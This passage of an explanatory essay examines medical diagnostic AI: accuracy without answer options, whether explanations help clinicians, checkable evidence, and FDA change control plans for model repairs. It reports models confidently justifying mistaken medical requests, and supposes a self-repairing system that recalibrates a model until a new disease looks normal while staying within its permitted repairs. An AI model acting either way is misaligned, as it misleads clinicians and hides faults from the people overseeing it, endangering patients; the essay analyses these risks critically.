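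But real patients don't arrive with a list of four possible diagnoses. On the collection these cases come from, OpenAI's older model o1 was right 61.9% of the time with options and 31.1% without them. A model that can pick a rare disease from a list may still fail to name it without one. The published cases may also have been in the models' training data.

About 58 errors would remain among the accepted diagnoses. A written explanation might help a clinician catch these, but only if wrong diagnoses tend to come with less convincing explanations than correct ones.

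Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician accepts its diagnosis whenever the explanation is convincing. If 90% of the explanations for correct diagnoses are convincing but only 30% of those for wrong ones, she accepts 72 correct diagnoses and six wrong ones, so 92% of the diagnoses she accepts are right. If 90% of the explanations for wrong diagnoses are also convincing, she accepts 72 correct diagnoses and 18 wrong ones. Only 80% of the diagnoses she accepts are then right, the same as if she had accepted them all, so the explanations have not helped her choose. They may have done harm if she checks less carefully because each diagnosis comes with an explanation.

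Guo and colleagues cite research in which models complied with illogical medical requests and often confidently justified the requests' mistaken assumptions. Asking for a longer explanation would therefore not necessarily help the clinician.

Explanations are more useful if a clinician can check them against something other than the model's own text. Suppose a system suggests Wilson's disease, a rare disorder in which copper builds up in the body. It could cite a brownish ring at the edge of the patient's cornea and a low level of the blood protein that carries copper. The clinician can examine the eye and look up the blood test. If there is no ring and the protein level is normal, she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

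Such an explanation is often enough to treat one patient, even if it doesn't show how the system reached the diagnosis. To find a fault like the one in the COVID-19 models, developers need evidence from inside the model, like that DeGrave and colleagues obtained.

### Repairs that need approval in advance

A clinician can refer a patient immediately, but a manufacturer may need permission to change the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that serves as a medical device and lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) describes this plan as a way to have modifications authorised as part of the original application. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers can then avoid a new submission each time they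 significantly modify the device.

The FDA published its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to Vecchione's summary in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assess their effects.

A plan for the pneumonia model might cover new X-ray machines of an expected kind. When a hospital buys one, the manufacturer would adjust the model on 2,000 scans from that machine, test it on another 500 and release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. A plan could similarly cover training on an unrepresented group, if the manufacturer has already identified the group.

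Nobody can write equally specific steps for a disease that medicine has not yet described. Suppose a self-repairing system detects a new pattern in the lungs and proposes an additional diagnosis. Even if the proposal is correct, it could fall outside the plan, and a change that significant would generally need a new submission. The same would apply to an unexpected repair from a system such as H-LLM. A manufacturer probably couldn't avoid the new submission by planning to make "whatever change the system recommends", because that doesn't describe a modification.

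The delay is a drawback if the repair is right, but the review also protects patients. A model trained on the first COVID-19 images could have passed an automatic test on similar images while relying on the letters printed in the corners. Human reviewers could at least have asked where the images came from.

A plan also creates a risk similar to that posed by HYDRA's fixed list of permitted repairs. If the plan covers new machines but not new diseases, a system that searches only for authorised repairs may treat every unfamiliar scan as an equipment problem. It could then recalibrate the model until a new disease looked normal, while complying with the plan at every step. To prevent this, the system has to diagnose the cause independently of the list of repairs it may carry out, and be able to report that no authorised repair fits.

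While the manufacturer seeks approval, the system can still identify the affected scans, show that they come from several machines and suggest which patients to test. The hospital can then stop using the model for similar cases and have radiologists read those scans, since neither step changes the device.
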